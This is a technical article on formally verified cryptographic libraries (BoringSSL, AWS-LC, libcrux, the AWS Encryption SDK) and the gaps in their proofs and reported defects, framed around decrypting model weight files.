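The loop that multiplies a point works through the secret number five bits at a time and picks a precomputed point from a table of 17. BoringSSL's source shows that the loop, the table lookup and the division needed at the end are all handwritten. If a programmer gets a table index wrong, the code adds the wrong point even if the arithmetic is correct. On Curve25519, BoringSSL combines calls to the generated arithmetic with code from an older public-domain implementation. In *boringssl notes* (2020), members of the Fiat-Crypto project examined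 these layers, looking for a way to fully verify one operation. Researchers have since used Fiat-Crypto in a small verified server that is separate from BoringSSL.

BoringSSL has a handwritten C routine for the extended greatest common divisor, which is useful for generating RSA keys. Fiat-Crypto contains a port of this routine with a proof, but that proof does not cover the C code because nothing formally connects the two. *GCD* (2026) warns that later differences between them may go unnoticed.

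The other side of a connection chooses what it sends, so a recipient using P-256 has to check that a received point lies on the curve. If it skips the check, an attacker can send a point from a weaker curve and learn something about the recipient's secret number from the reply. If the recipient keeps using the same secret number, the attacker can recover all of it by repeating the attack.

### The share of the weight path

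None of this code implements AES. When a server downloads a 1 TB weight file, it uses the generated arithmetic only to help set up the TLS session. Two point multiplications on Curve25519 take about 300,000 cycles, while decrypting the file with AES-GCM at one cycle per byte takes a trillion, over three million times as many. The key exchange still matters because anyone who learns the session key can read everything that TLS protects in that session.

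The same arithmetic helps check signatures, such as the one on the certificate that identifies the other machine. It is used in Ed25519, a signature scheme on Curve25519, and in ECDSA on P-256. Both schemes also calculate modulo a second prime, the number of curve points the scheme uses, and BoringSSL has no Fiat-Crypto code for that part. It also has none for RSA or for larger curves such as P-384.

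Post-quantum cryptography reduces the share further. A large quantum computer could break key exchange on both curves, so Chrome and many servers now combine Curve25519 with ML-KEM, an algorithm that NIST standardised in 2024. They derive the session key from both results, so an attacker has to break both to obtain it. Fiat-Crypto's proofs still cover the arithmetic of the Curve25519 half, but only the ML-KEM half protects the session against an attacker with a quantum computer. ML-KEM's polynomial coefficients are below 3,329 and fit into one machine word, so a generator of multi-limb arithmetic is of little use for it, and BoringSSL's directory of generated code contains nothing for it.

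An attacker could also record the traffic now and decrypt it once a capable quantum computer exists. If the TLS session carried only the encrypted weight file, the attacker would still need the data key to read the weights. The reply in step 3 carries that key, so that reply needs post-quantum protection more urgently than the terabyte of weights does.

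## AWS-LC: proofs about existing production code

AWS-LC is the general-purpose cryptographic library of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. Much of its code comes from BoringSSL and OpenSSL, whose programmers wrote it by hand without planning to verify it. But AWS and the company Galois have verified parts of the library, including the AES-GCM code that could decrypt the weights in step 4.

Replacing old code with verified new code, as EverCrypt and Fiat-Crypto do, has drawbacks for a company that already depends on the old code. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* (Boston, Breese and colleagues) points out that engineers have tested and audited OpenSSL and its variants for over a decade, and any rewrite risks losing the benefit of that work. Unmodified code also keeps its government certifications. AWS-LC still compiles if a verification tool breaks, because the tool is not part of the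 build.

### Running a program on symbols

The proofs of AES-GCM use SAW, the Software Analysis Workbench, which Galois develops. Engineers write the specification in Cryptol, a language designed for cryptographers. SAW runs the compiled program on symbols instead of numbers, so the output is a formula in the unknown input. An automatic solver checks whether this formula equals the Cryptol specification for every possible input.

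A small piece of the hash function SHA-384 shows the method. Its specification rotates a 64-bit word x to the right by three different distances (written >>>) and combines the results:

```
specification:   S0(x) = (x >>> 28) ⊕ (x >>> 34) ⊕ (x >>> 39)

assembly:        a = x
                 a = a >>> 5
                 a = a ⊕ x
                 a = a >>> 6
                 a = a ⊕ x
                 a = a >>> 28
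```

Of the rotation distances in the assembly, only 28 appears in the specification. Running the assembly on the symbol x gives (x >>> 5) ⊕ x after the third line and (x >>> 11) ⊕ (x >>> 6) ⊕ x after the fifth. The last line rotates all three terms by another 28 places, which gives distances of 39, 34 and 28. In the real program, these instructions are scattered among others that work on different parts of the hash, but the unrelated instructions do not affect the formula.

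The solver can prove this equation by itself, but it does not derive and use it when working on the much larger formula for the whole of SHA-384. The engineers therefore supplied about 30 such equations as rewrite rules, and the solver proved each one before SAW applied it. Boston and colleagues say that much of the project's intellectual difficulty lay in finding suitable rules.

SAW starts with the smallest functions and works upwards. Once it has proved that a function matches its Cryptol specification, it uses the specification in place of the function's code when verifying its callers. This also connects the assembly and C proofs, because SAW proves an assembly function first and then uses its specification when verifying the C code that calls it.

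The same process proves memory safety, because SAW can finish running a program only if every read and write stays inside an allocated object. The team usually proved memory safety before comparing any results with a specification.

### AES-256-GCM, first at fixed lengths

The first proofs covered the AES-256-GCM and SHA-384 code in AWS-LC as of January 2021. They also applied to BoringSSL, which had identical code at the time. The proofs started from EVP, the interface through which programs normally call OpenSSL and its descendants, rather than from the inner routines.

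The work took about nine person-months, including improvements to SAW. A reader has to study 435 lines of algorithm specifications and 168 lines about the interface to know what the proofs establish. SAW checks another 1,286 lines of proof scripts, so nobody needs to trust them. The proofs run in about half an hour, fast enough to repeat automatically when programmers change the library.

The trusted base includes SAW, the solvers and a hand-written model of x86 instructions based on Intel's manual. Boston and colleagues note that processor manuals contain errors, but they expect most mistakes in the model to make a proof fail, because one wrong bit inside a cipher changes the whole output. They consider mistakes in the specifications more likely. The proofs cover functional correctness and memory safety, but not timing.

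The proofs also held only for particular message lengths. SAW handled a loop by running through every iteration, so the number of iterations had to be fixed in advance. The engineers chose lengths that exercised every branch and inspected the loops manually to cover other lengths. A 64 MB piece of a weight file has about four million AES blocks, far too many to run through this way.

The GitHub change *Add unbounded AES-GCM verification, isolate newer SAW from other proofs* removes this limit for the loops that process most of the data. It uses induction, showing that if the program has handled all blocks so far correctly, it also handles the next one correctly. This required additional Cryptol code that follows the C program's loops more closely than the NIST standard does.

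The longer reach depends on induction. In its published list of verified code, AWS warns that SAW assumes the induction hypothesis without checking that the induction is well-founded, meaning that the chain of steps eventually reaches a starting point. SAW could therefore accept a circular argument as a proof. AWS also notes that the specification describes an optimised form of AES-GCM, so the proof does not show that the specification agrees with the two equations in the standard.

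### Conditions for a weight loader

The same list states the conditions under which each proof applies. For AES-GCM, they would affect a program that loads weights as follows.

| Condition | Consequence for the loader |
|---|---|
| x86-64 processor with AES-NI, PCLMULQDQ and AVX, but without AVX-512 | no proof for Arm servers or for many recent Intel and AMD servers |
| 256-bit key, 12-byte nonce, 16-byte tag | the usual choices already comply |
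| each call handles whole 16-byte blocks | the file may need padding at the end |
| no additional data | the tag can cover only the encrypted weights |
| allocating and freeing memory works correctly | the loader relies on unverified functions |

The first condition is the most restrictive, because many of the servers that now hold GPUs have AVX-512, a set of wider vector instructions. The condition is also easy to overlook, because AWS-LC's front page lists AES-GCM as verified for any x86-64 processor with the other three extensions (AWS, 2026).

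The loader can work under the ban on additional data. Programs often put a chunk's number in this field so that an attacker cannot swap two chunks unnoticed. If the loader derives each nonce from the chunk's position, as `encrypt_file` did, a chunk in the wrong place still fails the tag check. Deriving nonces this way is safe as long as every file has its own data key.

SAW examines the output of one compiler, Clang 10, so the result applies to other compilers only if they produce equivalent code. SAW cannot verify the code when Clang merges certain small functions into larger ones, so AWS patches the source to prevent this before running the proofs. The verified program therefore differs slightly from the one customers build, although the project aimed to leave the source unchanged. One of the patched functions, `value_barrier_w`, exists only to stop Clang from optimising away the protection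 against timing leaks.

Newer compilers can break a proof without introducing any bug. In 2025 sauclovian-g, a contributor to SAW, tried to restore an AWS-LC proof to SAW's own automatic checks, and the part about SHA-512 failed. Another contributor suspected that a newer version of Clang had optimised the code further. Changes to AWS-LC can also break proofs. After its programmers moved the code that chooses between processor-specific versions of SHA-2 from assembly to C in 2024, pennyannn had to adapt the proof (*Update SHA proof for "moving AArch64/X86_64 dispatching to C" changes*, 2024). AWS (2024) lists keeping proofs up to date with new optimisations among the main difficulties of verifying such a library.

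### Unwrapping a data key with AES-KW

The loader needs the unwrapped data key before it can decrypt any weights. AWS-LC has verified code for one common key-wrapping method, AES Key Wrap (AES-KW), which encrypts a key under a wrapping key K without a nonce.

The algorithm cuts the data key into pieces of 8 bytes, R₁ to Rₙ, and puts a fixed check value A in front of them. It then makes six passes over the pieces:

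```
A = A6A6A6A6A6A6A6A6   (hexadecimal)
t = 0
repeat 6 times:
    for i = 1 to n:
        t = t + 1
        B = AES_K(A ‖ Rᵢ)
        A  = (first 8 bytes of B) ⊕ t
        Rᵢ = last 8 bytes of B
output A ‖ R₁ ‖ … ‖ Rₙ
```

A 256-bit data key has four pieces, so wrapping it takes 24 AES operations and produces 40 bytes. In each operation, A carries the effect of one piece into the next. After six passes, every byte of the output depends on every byte of the data key.

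To unwrap the key, the program runs the steps backwards, counting t down from 24 to 1 and using AES decryption instead of encryption. It accepts the result only if A equals the original check value. If an attacker has changed even one bit of the 40 bytes, the change spreads in the same way, and A comes out as 8 random-looking bytes. The chance that these match the check value is about 1 in 2⁶⁴.

Wrapping the same data key twice under the same wrapping key gives the same 40 bytes, so an observer can tell that the keys are equal. This is harmless for random data keys that each encrypt one file. However, AES-KW needs no nonce, so software can't reuse one by mistake. A padded variant, AES-KWP, accepts keys of other lengths and replaces half of the check value with the key's length.

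SAW proofs cover both variants with 256-bit wrapping keys on x86-64 processors. According to AWS's slides, the proofs are about 700 lines long and run in under four minutes. Unlike the later AES-GCM proofs, they hold only for a limited number of input lengths, though for every possible value at each length. Anyone relying on them for 32-byte data keys needs to check that 32 bytes is one of those lengths.

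The proofs do not ensure that the program calling the unwrapping function checks its return value. If the program ignores a failure, it may use whatever bytes are in the output buffer as the data key. With AES-GCM, the error would then show up at the first tag check.

### Proofs about bytes of machine code

For public-key cryptography, AWS-LC increasingly uses s2n-bignum, a library of assembly functions for arithmetic with large numbers. AWS engineers wrote these functions together with proofs in HOL Light, a proof assistant created by their colleague John Harrison. HOL Light lets a person guide the proof, which helps because fully automatic solvers do badly with multiplication of large numbers.

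The proofs start from the bytes that the processor executes. A formal model of the Arm or x86-64 instruction set describes what each instruction does to registers and memory. In simplified form, a theorem looks like this:

```
if      memory contains these bytes of machine code,
        the processor starts at the first of them,
        and the input buffer holds x
then    when the code finishes, the output buffer holds f(x)
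```

The theorem is about the final bytes, so nobody has to trust a compiler or an assembler. AWS (2024) names three remaining assumptions: the processor model is accurate, the specification f is right, and HOL Light is sound. Only a few hundred lines of HOL Light have to be correct. AWS tests the processor model by running random instructions on real hardware and comparing the results with the model's predictions. AWS (2026) still treats all three assumptions as questions to examine.

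The s2n-bignum functions cover more of the computation than Fiat-Crypto's code does in BoringSSL. For key exchange on Curve25519, AWS-LC uses s2n-bignum for the entire multiplication of a point by a secret number, including the loop, which BoringSSL's programmers wrote by hand in their own library. It does the same for P-256, P-384 and P-521.

AWS has since added proofs of memory safety and constant-time behaviour. Amazon Science's *Formally verified AES-XTS* reports that these proofs cover every s2n-bignum routine identified for use in AWS-LC as of October 2025. For these routines, an optimising compiler cannot reintroduce the timing leaks that Schneider and colleagues found in other libraries.

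### AES-XTS, for disks

AES-XTS is the first AES algorithm in s2n-bignum. It encrypts disks, including AWS's EBS virtual disks, so an encrypted weight file stored on one may also be encrypted with AES-XTS.

A disk needs to read and write any sector without touching the others, and each encrypted sector has to fit exactly where the plaintext was. AES-XTS uses two keys, K₁ and K₂. For block Pⱼ in sector s, with j counting from zero, it computes a tweak Tⱼ and then the ciphertext Cⱼ:

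```
Tⱼ = AES_K₂(s) ⊗ αʲ
Cⱼ = AES_K₁(Pⱼ ⊕ Tⱼ) ⊕ Tⱼ
```

Here ⊗ is multiplication in a field with 2¹²⁸ elements, as in GHASH, and α is a fixed element of that field. Multiplying by α takes a shift and sometimes an exclusive-or with a constant, so the tweaks for successive blocks are quick to compute. Because the tweak depends on the position, identical data in two places on the disk gives different ciphertext. If the data does not end on a block boundary, the algorithm fills the last block with bytes from the previous ciphertext block, a technique called ciphertext stealing.

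Because the ciphertext has the same length as the plaintext, it has no room for an authentication tag. AES under a given key maps 16-byte blocks one-to-one, so an altered block still decrypts without an error. If an attacker flips one bit on the disk, one block decrypts to 16 random-looking bytes, which replace eight weights in a file of 16-bit weights. An attacker who kept an earlier copy of the disk can also put an old block back in its original place, where it decrypts to its old contents. The loader can detect such changes to the weights only if the file has its own protection, such as AES-GCM tags.

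The verification team started from AWS-LC's assembly for Arm processors, which handles five blocks at once. Its main loop had several exits and changed its counter repeatedly to avoid reading past the end of the input. The engineers simplified the loop, partly so that SLOTHY, a program that reorders Arm instructions for speed, could process it. For 512-byte inputs, the new version ran about as fast as the old one or slightly faster.

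The theorem, published in 2026, covers encryption and decryption with 256-bit AES keys for every length from 16 bytes to 16 MB, provided that certain memory areas do not overlap. The team proved it case by case for short inputs. For longer ones they used a loop invariant, a statement about registers, tweaks and memory that stays true after every pass through the loop. The proof is the largest in s2n-bignum.

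The specification was harder to write than the one-line specification for modular multiplication because it has to spell out the steps of the IEEE disk encryption standard. The engineers tested it on concrete inputs before they began the main proof.

When Amazon Science described the work, the team had finished the proofs of memory safety and constant-time behaviour for the ciphertext-stealing routines, where reading past a buffer is a particular danger, but not for the rest of encryption and decryption. In January 2026, AWS-LC's front page did not yet list AES-XTS among the functions taken from s2n-bignum.

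### Missing elliptic-curve proofs

In May 2024, the list of code verified with SAW also included three entries for the curve P-384: key generation, ECDH key exchange and ECDSA signatures. These proofs, the most ambitious in the project, used SAW for the C code, Coq for the mathematics of curve points, and HOL Light for the field arithmetic. The entry for key generation alone was more than 20,000 lines long.

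The SAW and Coq proofs used Fiat-Crypto's specification of field arithmetic, while the code that AWS-LC normally ran came from s2n-bignum, which had been verified against a different specification. The two specifications are clearly meant to describe the same arithmetic, but nobody had formally proved that they do. A user could avoid this gap by building AWS-LC with Fiat-Crypto's code instead.

The proofs also relied on assumptions about some of the riskier steps. The ECDH proof applied only to public keys that pass the validity checks, and nobody had verified those checks, which include testing that a received point lies on the curve. The ECDSA proof assumed that the random number generator returned a suitable value on its first call.

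By January 2026 all three entries had disappeared from AWS-LC's front page. They are still in the source text of the proof repository's page, as copied at Ecosyste.ms' *awslabs/aws-lc-verification*, but are commented out, along with the entry for HKDF, which derives keys. Ecosyste.ms dates the repository's latest change to 11 June 2025, so AWS had probably withdrawn the entries by then.

AWS gives no reason on either page. A change in the library may explain part of it. In 2024 AWS used s2n-bignum only for field arithmetic on P-384. By 2026 it also used s2n-bignum for point doubling and for multiplying points by secret numbers. If these functions replaced the C code that the SAW and Coq proofs described, the old proofs no longer matched the library. This would not explain HKDF, which does not use elliptic curves, so there was probably another cause as well.

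If this explanation is right, the central calculation now has a better proof that does not depend on a compiler. But the old proofs extended up to the EVP functions that programs call. For P-384, the 2026 lists contain nothing that covers the code between those functions and the assembly.

### Defects reported in 2026

AISLE, a company that uses AI to search software for vulnerabilities, audited AWS's cryptographic code in 2026. AWS published advisories on four defects in AWS-LC that year.

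| Advisory | Part of AWS-LC | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-3336 | PKCS#7, a format for signed messages | with several signers, the code properly checked only the last one's certificate chain |
| CVE-2026-3337 | AES-CCM, another authenticated encryption algorithm | the time taken to decrypt could reveal whether a tag was valid |
| CVE-2026-3338 | PKCS#7 | an attacker could bypass the signature check on messages with certain signed attributes |
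| CVE-2026-4428 | certificate revocation lists | a revoked certificate could pass as valid |

All four defects are outside the proofs, because neither the SAW list nor the s2n-bignum function list includes PKCS#7, AES-CCM or certificate handling. AWS said the defects did not affect any AWS services, but customers who build AWS-LC into their own software had to update it.

Three of the defects are logic errors, which a functional correctness proof with the right specification could have caught. A proof like the one for AES-GCM would not have caught the timing leak in AES-CCM.

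None of these defects lets an attacker decrypt AES-GCM ciphertext, but they could still matter to a server that loads weights. Suppose the server's owner signs a list of approved weight files in PKCS#7 format, and the loader checks the signature with AWS-LC. An attacker might use CVE-2026-3338 to get the loader to accept a forged list and run a different model, even though every verified function worked correctly.

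## libcrux: defects found in and around verified code

libcrux is a cryptographic library in Rust, a programming language whose compiler prevents most memory errors. Cryspen, the company that develops it, employs Bhargavan as chief research scientist. Kobeissi (2026), in *Verification Theatre*, describes thirteen defects in libcrux and in hpke-rs, another Cryspen library. He works at Symbolic Software, which audits cryptographic software, and newer versions of his texts call Cryspen "CE Labs". Most of the defects were in code without proofs, but he also reports errors in specifications and in a proof that no tool was checking.

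### How the library is put together

Some of libcrux comes from HACL*. For example, a tool compiled HACL*'s verified C code for ChaCha20-Poly1305 into Rust, according to Cryspen's *libcrux-aead 0.0.4*. Cryspen's programmers write the Rust code for ML-KEM and the post-quantum signature algorithm ML-DSA themselves, and verify it with hax, which translates Rust into F*. Unverified, hand-written Rust interfaces connect all this code to the programs that use it.

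hax works in the opposite direction to KaRaMeL, from the program to F*. It reads the Rust program through the Rust compiler, replaces loops, references and changeable variables in 35 steps, and prints the result in F*. Programmers put preconditions and postconditions into the Rust file as annotations. Even an ordinary addition then needs a proof:

```
Rust:   n + 1
F*:     n +! 1      allowed only with a proof that the sum fits into n's type
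```

In *Verifying Libcrux's ML-KEM* (2024), Bhargavan, Franceschino and colleagues used this method to prove that their code never crashes and returns correct results. The HACL* proofs also cover secret independence, which Cryspen, in *libcrux library*, does not claim for code verified with hax. The Rust compiler works from the original program, not the F* version that hax produces, so if hax makes a mistake, the proof can be correct but apply to a different program from the one that runs.

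Cryspen's *libcrux 0.0.4* is titled "The Formally Verified Cryptography Library". In it, Cryspen describes libcrux as a pre-release and asks anyone who wants to use it in production to contact the maintainers first.

### A fallback for a missing Arm instruction

The hash function SHA-3 repeatedly takes the exclusive-or of two 64-bit words and rotates the result. Some Arm processors do both in one instruction. For the others, libcrux had a hand-written fallback, which built the rotation from two shifts. According to Miggo, a security company that examined the fix, one of the shifts used the wrong input. In simplified form:

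```
x = a ⊕ b

correct:   (x << n) | (x >> (64 − n))
libcrux:   (b << n) | (x >> (64 − n))
```

With 8-bit words, let a be 00000001, b be 00000010 and n be 1. Then x is 00000011, and the correct result is 00000110, but the faulty code returns 00000100. SHA-3 mixes its words so thoroughly that one wrong bit changes the whole hash.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use SHA-3 to expand short seeds into long lists of numbers, so the fault produced wrong shared secrets and invalid signatures (GitLab, *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64*, 2025). Filippo Valsorda reported it in November 2025, after the same seed produced different public keys on a Mac and on an Arm server running Alpine Linux. Two machines with the same fault could still agree on a key, but they would be using a hash function that nobody had analysed.

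Cryspen fixed the fallback in version 0.0.4. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced the bug, in code that his Arm machines never ran. Testing had missed the byte-order mistakes in HACL*'s C stubs in much the same way.

### A 32-bit counter in hpke-rs

hpke-rs implements HPKE, a standard for encrypting messages to a public key. A key service could use it in step 3 to return the data key. A sender can also set up an HPKE context once and encrypt many messages with it. The library numbers the messages and computes each nonce from the number.

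hpke-rs kept this number in 32 bits, although the standard allows for 96. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* (2026) points out that the library did check for the upper limit, but compared the counter with a value that 32 bits can never reach. In a debug build, Rust stops the program when an addition overflows. In the release builds that people normally deploy, the counter went from 4,294,967,295 back to 0, and the next message reused the first nonce.

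A context that sent weights in 64 KB pieces would reach this point, about four billion messages, after 281 TB. Returning a data key takes only one message, and RustSec, which publishes advisories about Rust packages, confirms in *Nonce Reuse in HPKE Context* (2026) that the functions for single messages are unaffected. RustSec still rated the defect critical, at 9.3 out of 10. Cryspen called it a "potential overflow" in its release notes, which are reproduced in OSV's *Bug fixes in hpke-rs, hpke-rs-rust-crypto* (2026). The consequences justify the high score, but few applications will send that many messages in one context.

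Since version 0.6.0, the counter has had 64 bits, and the library returns an error if it overflows. The counter code had no proofs. If Cryspen had put it through hax, F* would have required a proof that the addition stays within 32 bits, and no such proof was possible with the old check.

### A failed decryption that crashed the program

libcrux-psq is a protocol that sets up shared keys with post-quantum protection. When it received a message encrypted with AES-GCM, it called the decryption function, which returns an error if the tag is wrong. The next line decided what to do with that error:

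```
decrypt(key, nonce, ciphertext, tag)
    .unwrap()             stop the program if there was an error
    // .map_err(...)      pass the error to the caller (commented out)
```

The programmers had written the correct line of code but left it inactive, so an attacker could crash the process with a single malformed message. RustSec's *Panic in libcrux-psq on decryption of malformed AES-GCM ciphertext* (2026) rates the effect on availability as high and lists none on confidentiality or integrity. A weight server with this fault would not accept tampered data, but an attacker on the network could keep it from running.

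This defect was in unverified code that called other unverified code. Symbolic Software describes the called function as verified, and says an unverified wrapper threw away the correct error it returned. But according to Cryspen's documentation, nobody has verified the library's AES-GCM yet. Rust Digger's *libcrux-aesgcm* (2025) shows the package labelled "pre-verification" in January 2026, before the dispute began, and Cryspen's *libcrux-aead 0.0.8*, a later release, also describes AES-GCM as unverified.

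ChaCha20-Poly1305 is a better example of the pattern Symbolic Software had in mind. The cipher itself comes from HACL*, but RustSec reports that libcrux's encryption function crashed if a program supplied an output buffer longer than necessary.

RustSec's *Non-constant time Authentication Tag Check in AES-GCM Decryption* (2026) explains that compilers could turn libcrux's AES-GCM tag comparison into code whose running time depended on the tag. An attacker who can submit the same ciphertext many times might use the timing to learn the correct tag and forge a message. Cryspen replaced the comparison in version 0.0.9 and checked the compiled result, but it gives no guarantee for future compilers. To use verified code from libcrux, a weight loader would need to use ChaCha20-Poly1305 instead of AES-GCM.

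### A rounding error in the ML-KEM specification

ML-KEM shortens its ciphertexts by rounding. The sender reduces each coefficient, a number from 0 to 3,328, to a smaller number y of d bits. The recipient scales y back up to the whole number nearest to 3329·y / 2ᵈ. Programs usually do this by adding half the divisor and then discarding the remainder of the division:

```
NIST standard:        (3329·y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
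F* specification:     (3329·y + 1664) / 2ᵈ
```

The number 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It belongs in the sender's formula, which divides by 3329, and Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) suggests that the specification's author copied it from there. For d = 4 and y = 1, the standard gives 3337/16, which rounds down to 208, while the specification gives 4993/16, which rounds down to 312.

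Symbolic Software slightly overstates the error by claiming that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d that it lists. For d = 11, where the divisor is 2048 and half of it is 1024, the formulas agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 possible inputs, including zero.

The Rust code rounds correctly, so users got correct results. F* did not detect the mismatch because the developers had "admitted" the module that connects the encryption code to the specification, so F* accepted the module's claims without proof. Cryspen's status table nevertheless listed the module as verified for correctness. The wrong formula had been in the specification since its first version in August 2024. HACL*'s developers tested their specifications on published examples, and a similar test would probably have exposed the error.

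Symbolic Software later reported three more errors of this kind, the last in its *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026).

| Claimed error | Fault in the running code | Why F* did not catch it |
|---|---|---|
| ML-KEM decompression adds the wrong number before dividing | none, the Rust code is correct | the developers had admitted the connecting proof |
| The ML-KEM encryption specification adds polynomials in two incompatible representations | none, the Rust code converts them first | the developers had admitted the connecting proof |
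| A lemma states that 12-bit numbers fit into one bit | none claimed | the default settings skip the proofs in this slow module |
| The specification of a multiplication for Intel's AVX2 instructions is wrong | none claimed | F* accepts it as an axiom, without proof |

The false axiom is potentially the most damaging of these defects, because anything can be proved from a contradiction. A proof that uses such an axiom may be worthless even if F* checks every step.

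### Cryspen's reply

On 12 February 2026, a week after Symbolic Software's first article, Bhargavan published a general explanation of what his projects verify. He wrote, "So far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He acknowledged the Arm fallback and a mistake in an unverified wrapper for Ed25519 signatures. Symbolic Software published its three ML-KEM claims in response and its ML-DSA claim on 19 February, so his statement does not address any of the four.

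The statement is still literally true, because none of the four shows verified Rust code computing a wrong result. But if F* never checked a module's proof, the module was not verified, and the lack of known errors in it is not evidence about verification. The status table was wrong about such modules. Bhargavan also counts two faulty specifications among HACL*'s bugs, and by that standard libcrux now has at least two as well.

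The two sides also disagree about how often Cryspen runs its proofs. According to Bhargavan, all the code must pass verification again before any change goes into the library. Symbolic Software searched the repository and found no automatic run that enabled the proofs of the slow modules. Both can be true if the automatic run succeeds with those proofs skipped, but then a successful run verifies less of the code than Bhargavan's description suggests. He did say Cryspen had begun to revise its documentation that week.

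The dispute was also about conduct. Symbolic Software accuses Cryspen of fixing the Arm fallback without telling users, and says that an outsider had to write the security advisory. It also says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account and rejected its fixes, then merged the same fixes four days later. Bhargavan asked reviewers to work constructively and be patient while the company investigated. GitLab's *Bug-Fixes in libcrux-ecdh, libcrux-ed25519, libcrux-psq* (2026) shows that by mid-February, Cryspen had a policy of publishing an advisory for every release that fixes bugs. Symbolic Software also has a commercial interest, since it sells audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs.

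### Thirteen defects and a comparison with AWS

Kobeissi places nine of the thirteen defects he reports in unverified code and the other four, shown in the table above, in specifications and proofs. Eleven of the thirteen were new. The nine in unverified code include a byte-order bug that caused real decryption failures in Signal's post-quantum message encryption, and two faults in the code that checks ML-DSA signatures. One of those faults disabled a required check that the numbers in a signature are small enough, so the code accepted signatures it should have rejected.

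Some of the thirteen defects are serious and others are minor. The Ed25519 mistake reduced the number of possible keys from 2²⁵⁶ to 2²⁵¹, but Symbolic Software itself says that is still far too many to search. Another defect lets someone turn a valid ECDSA signature into a second valid signature on the same message. This matters for Bitcoin, whose rules address it, but does not affect a loader that only checks whether a signature is valid.

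The paper sorts the defects into five types of failure at the verification boundary and proposes a lightweight method for finding them. The case of the 12-bit lemma illustrates what such an audit can involve. Symbolic Software compared three descriptions of the same module. The status table listed it as fully verified, the comment at the top of the file described its proofs as only loosely checked, and the build settings skipped the proofs. An auditor can make this comparison without understanding the mathematics.

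Kobeissi applied the same categories to AWS's verified cryptography and found all the same types of failure. In his view, the projects differ in their use of systematic documentation, automatic proof runs and clear statements about scope to manage these failures. AWS, for example, published a list of conditions for its AES-GCM proof, whereas readers of Cryspen's status table had to inspect the build settings to learn that some proofs never ran. *Cryspen's Approach to TLS* (2026), by Kobeissi's company Symbolic Software, extends the criticism to Cryspen's TLS code.

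### What the translation from Rust to F* can lose

Enabling every proof would not show that the code is correct if hax changes the program's meaning in translation. Kobeissi (2026) argues in *Verification Facade* that the translation can lose behaviour that security depends on. He identifies three causes: translation steps that distort the program, operations that are assumed in F* without a description of their results, and annotations that let programmers insert unproved claims.

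Translation to F* can distort loops. ML-DSA generates a candidate signature, tests it and tries again if the signature could reveal something about the secret key. Programmers naturally write this as a `while` loop. If they omit an annotation explaining why the loop ends, hax produces F* code from which nobody can prove anything about the loop's effect. Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* notes that a correct loop and one with its test reversed would then look equally acceptable.

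Arithmetic can also behave differently in the F* version and the Rust code. An overflow stops the program in F*, but a release build of the Rust code continues with a wrong number, as hpke-rs did. The proof rules out overflow only for callers that meet the function's precondition. For rotations, the library that accompanies hax gives F* only the type of the result, so F* cannot distinguish a rotation by 16 bits from one by 15, although ciphers and hash functions depend on the exact distance.

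Kobeissi wrote five small programs to demonstrate what these gaps in hax can let through. None is a defect in libcrux. F* fully accepted three of them, and the other two failed for a reason he considers unrelated. One of the five depends on a programmer asserting something false, which a reviewer could find by searching for such assertions. Symbolic Software grants that hax provides real verification for loops with a fixed range and arithmetic with explicit limits, which covers a good deal of cryptographic code.

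Symbolic Software says it told hax's maintainers before publishing and that the loop problem needs only a one-line fix. Fixing other gaps, such as the way hax removes references, would require hax to translate programs from a later stage of compilation. The maintainers do not appear to have published a response. Bhargavan's February article had already named hax among the tools that users must trust, but it did not mention these gaps.

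## The AWS Encryption SDK: envelope encryption written in Dafny

Most of the defects in Cryspen's libraries were outside the ciphers, in code that counts messages, passes buffers and handles errors. The AWS Encryption SDK, a library that programs use to encrypt data before storing it, has proofs for some code of this kind. It handles envelope encryption, with a new data key for each message, and numbers the nonces, so an owner of model weights doesn't have to write a loop like `encrypt_file`. AWS developed part of the SDK in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, and compiles that part to several languages.

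### A nonce function in Dafny

Dafny comes from Microsoft Research, and Amazon's Automated Reasoning group now supports it, as *From Natural Language to Verified Code* (2026) notes. The programmer writes contracts like the one for `encrypt_chunk` next to ordinary code. Even for a simple method, the contract can take more lines than the code.

The SDK cuts each message into numbered pieces called frames, and its function IVSeq turns a frame's number into a 12-byte nonce. AWS specifies eight zero bytes followed by the number as four bytes. Dafny drops contracts when it compiles a program, so the Go version on pkg.go.dev, the package index of the Go language, shows only the types of IVSeq's inputs and output. As an illustration, this contract and lemma would express AWS's rule:

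```
function IVSeq(suite, n: uint32): seq<uint8>
    requires  suite.ivLength == 12
    ensures   |IVSeq(suite, n)| == 12
{
    [0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0] + UInt32ToSeq(n)
}

lemma NoncesDiffer(suite, m: uint32, n: uint32)
    requires  suite.ivLength == 12 && m != n
    ensures   IVSeq(suite, m) != IVSeq(suite, n)
```

The `suite` is the chosen set of algorithms, with their key and nonce lengths. The function guarantees a nonce of the right length. The lemma, which exists only for verification and never runs, proves that different frame numbers give different nonces.

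To check a contract, Dafny translates it and the code into an intermediate language called Boogie, which produces logical formulas for the solver Z3. *ATLAS* (2025) gives the general form of such a formula:

```
P ⟹ wp(s, Q)
```

P is the precondition, s the code and Q the postcondition. The expression wp(s, Q) is the weakest condition that, if true before s runs, guarantees Q afterwards. Suppose a loop over the frames contains `n := n + 1`, where n has 32 bits. The new value must be at most 2³² − 1, so the weakest precondition is n + 1 ≤ 2³² − 1. Dafny accepts the line only if this condition follows from the code before it, so the programmer has to reject oversized messages first.

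Z3 often can't complete a proof without a hint from the programmer. For the lemma, the hint might be that converting a number to four bytes and back gives the same number. If two nonces were equal, converting their last four bytes back to numbers would give m = n, which the precondition rules out. Mugnier, Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) found in *Laurel* that such hints make up 4 to 11 percent of the lines in large industrial Dafny projects. Their tool, which uses a language model to generate the missing hint, succeeded in 82 of 145 cases.

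The contract leaves out the key, so it does not rule out the mistake in `encrypt_file`, where two messages encrypted under one key used the same nonces. The contract also allows a caller to pass the same frame number twice. Other parts of the SDK have to prevent both mistakes.

### Which versions contain Dafny code

AWS has to compile the SDK's Dafny source to another language before it can run, and has done this for only some versions of the SDK. A companion library, the Material Providers Library (MPL), creates, wraps and unwraps data keys. AWS writes the MPL in Dafny and releases it for Java, .NET, Python, Rust and Go.

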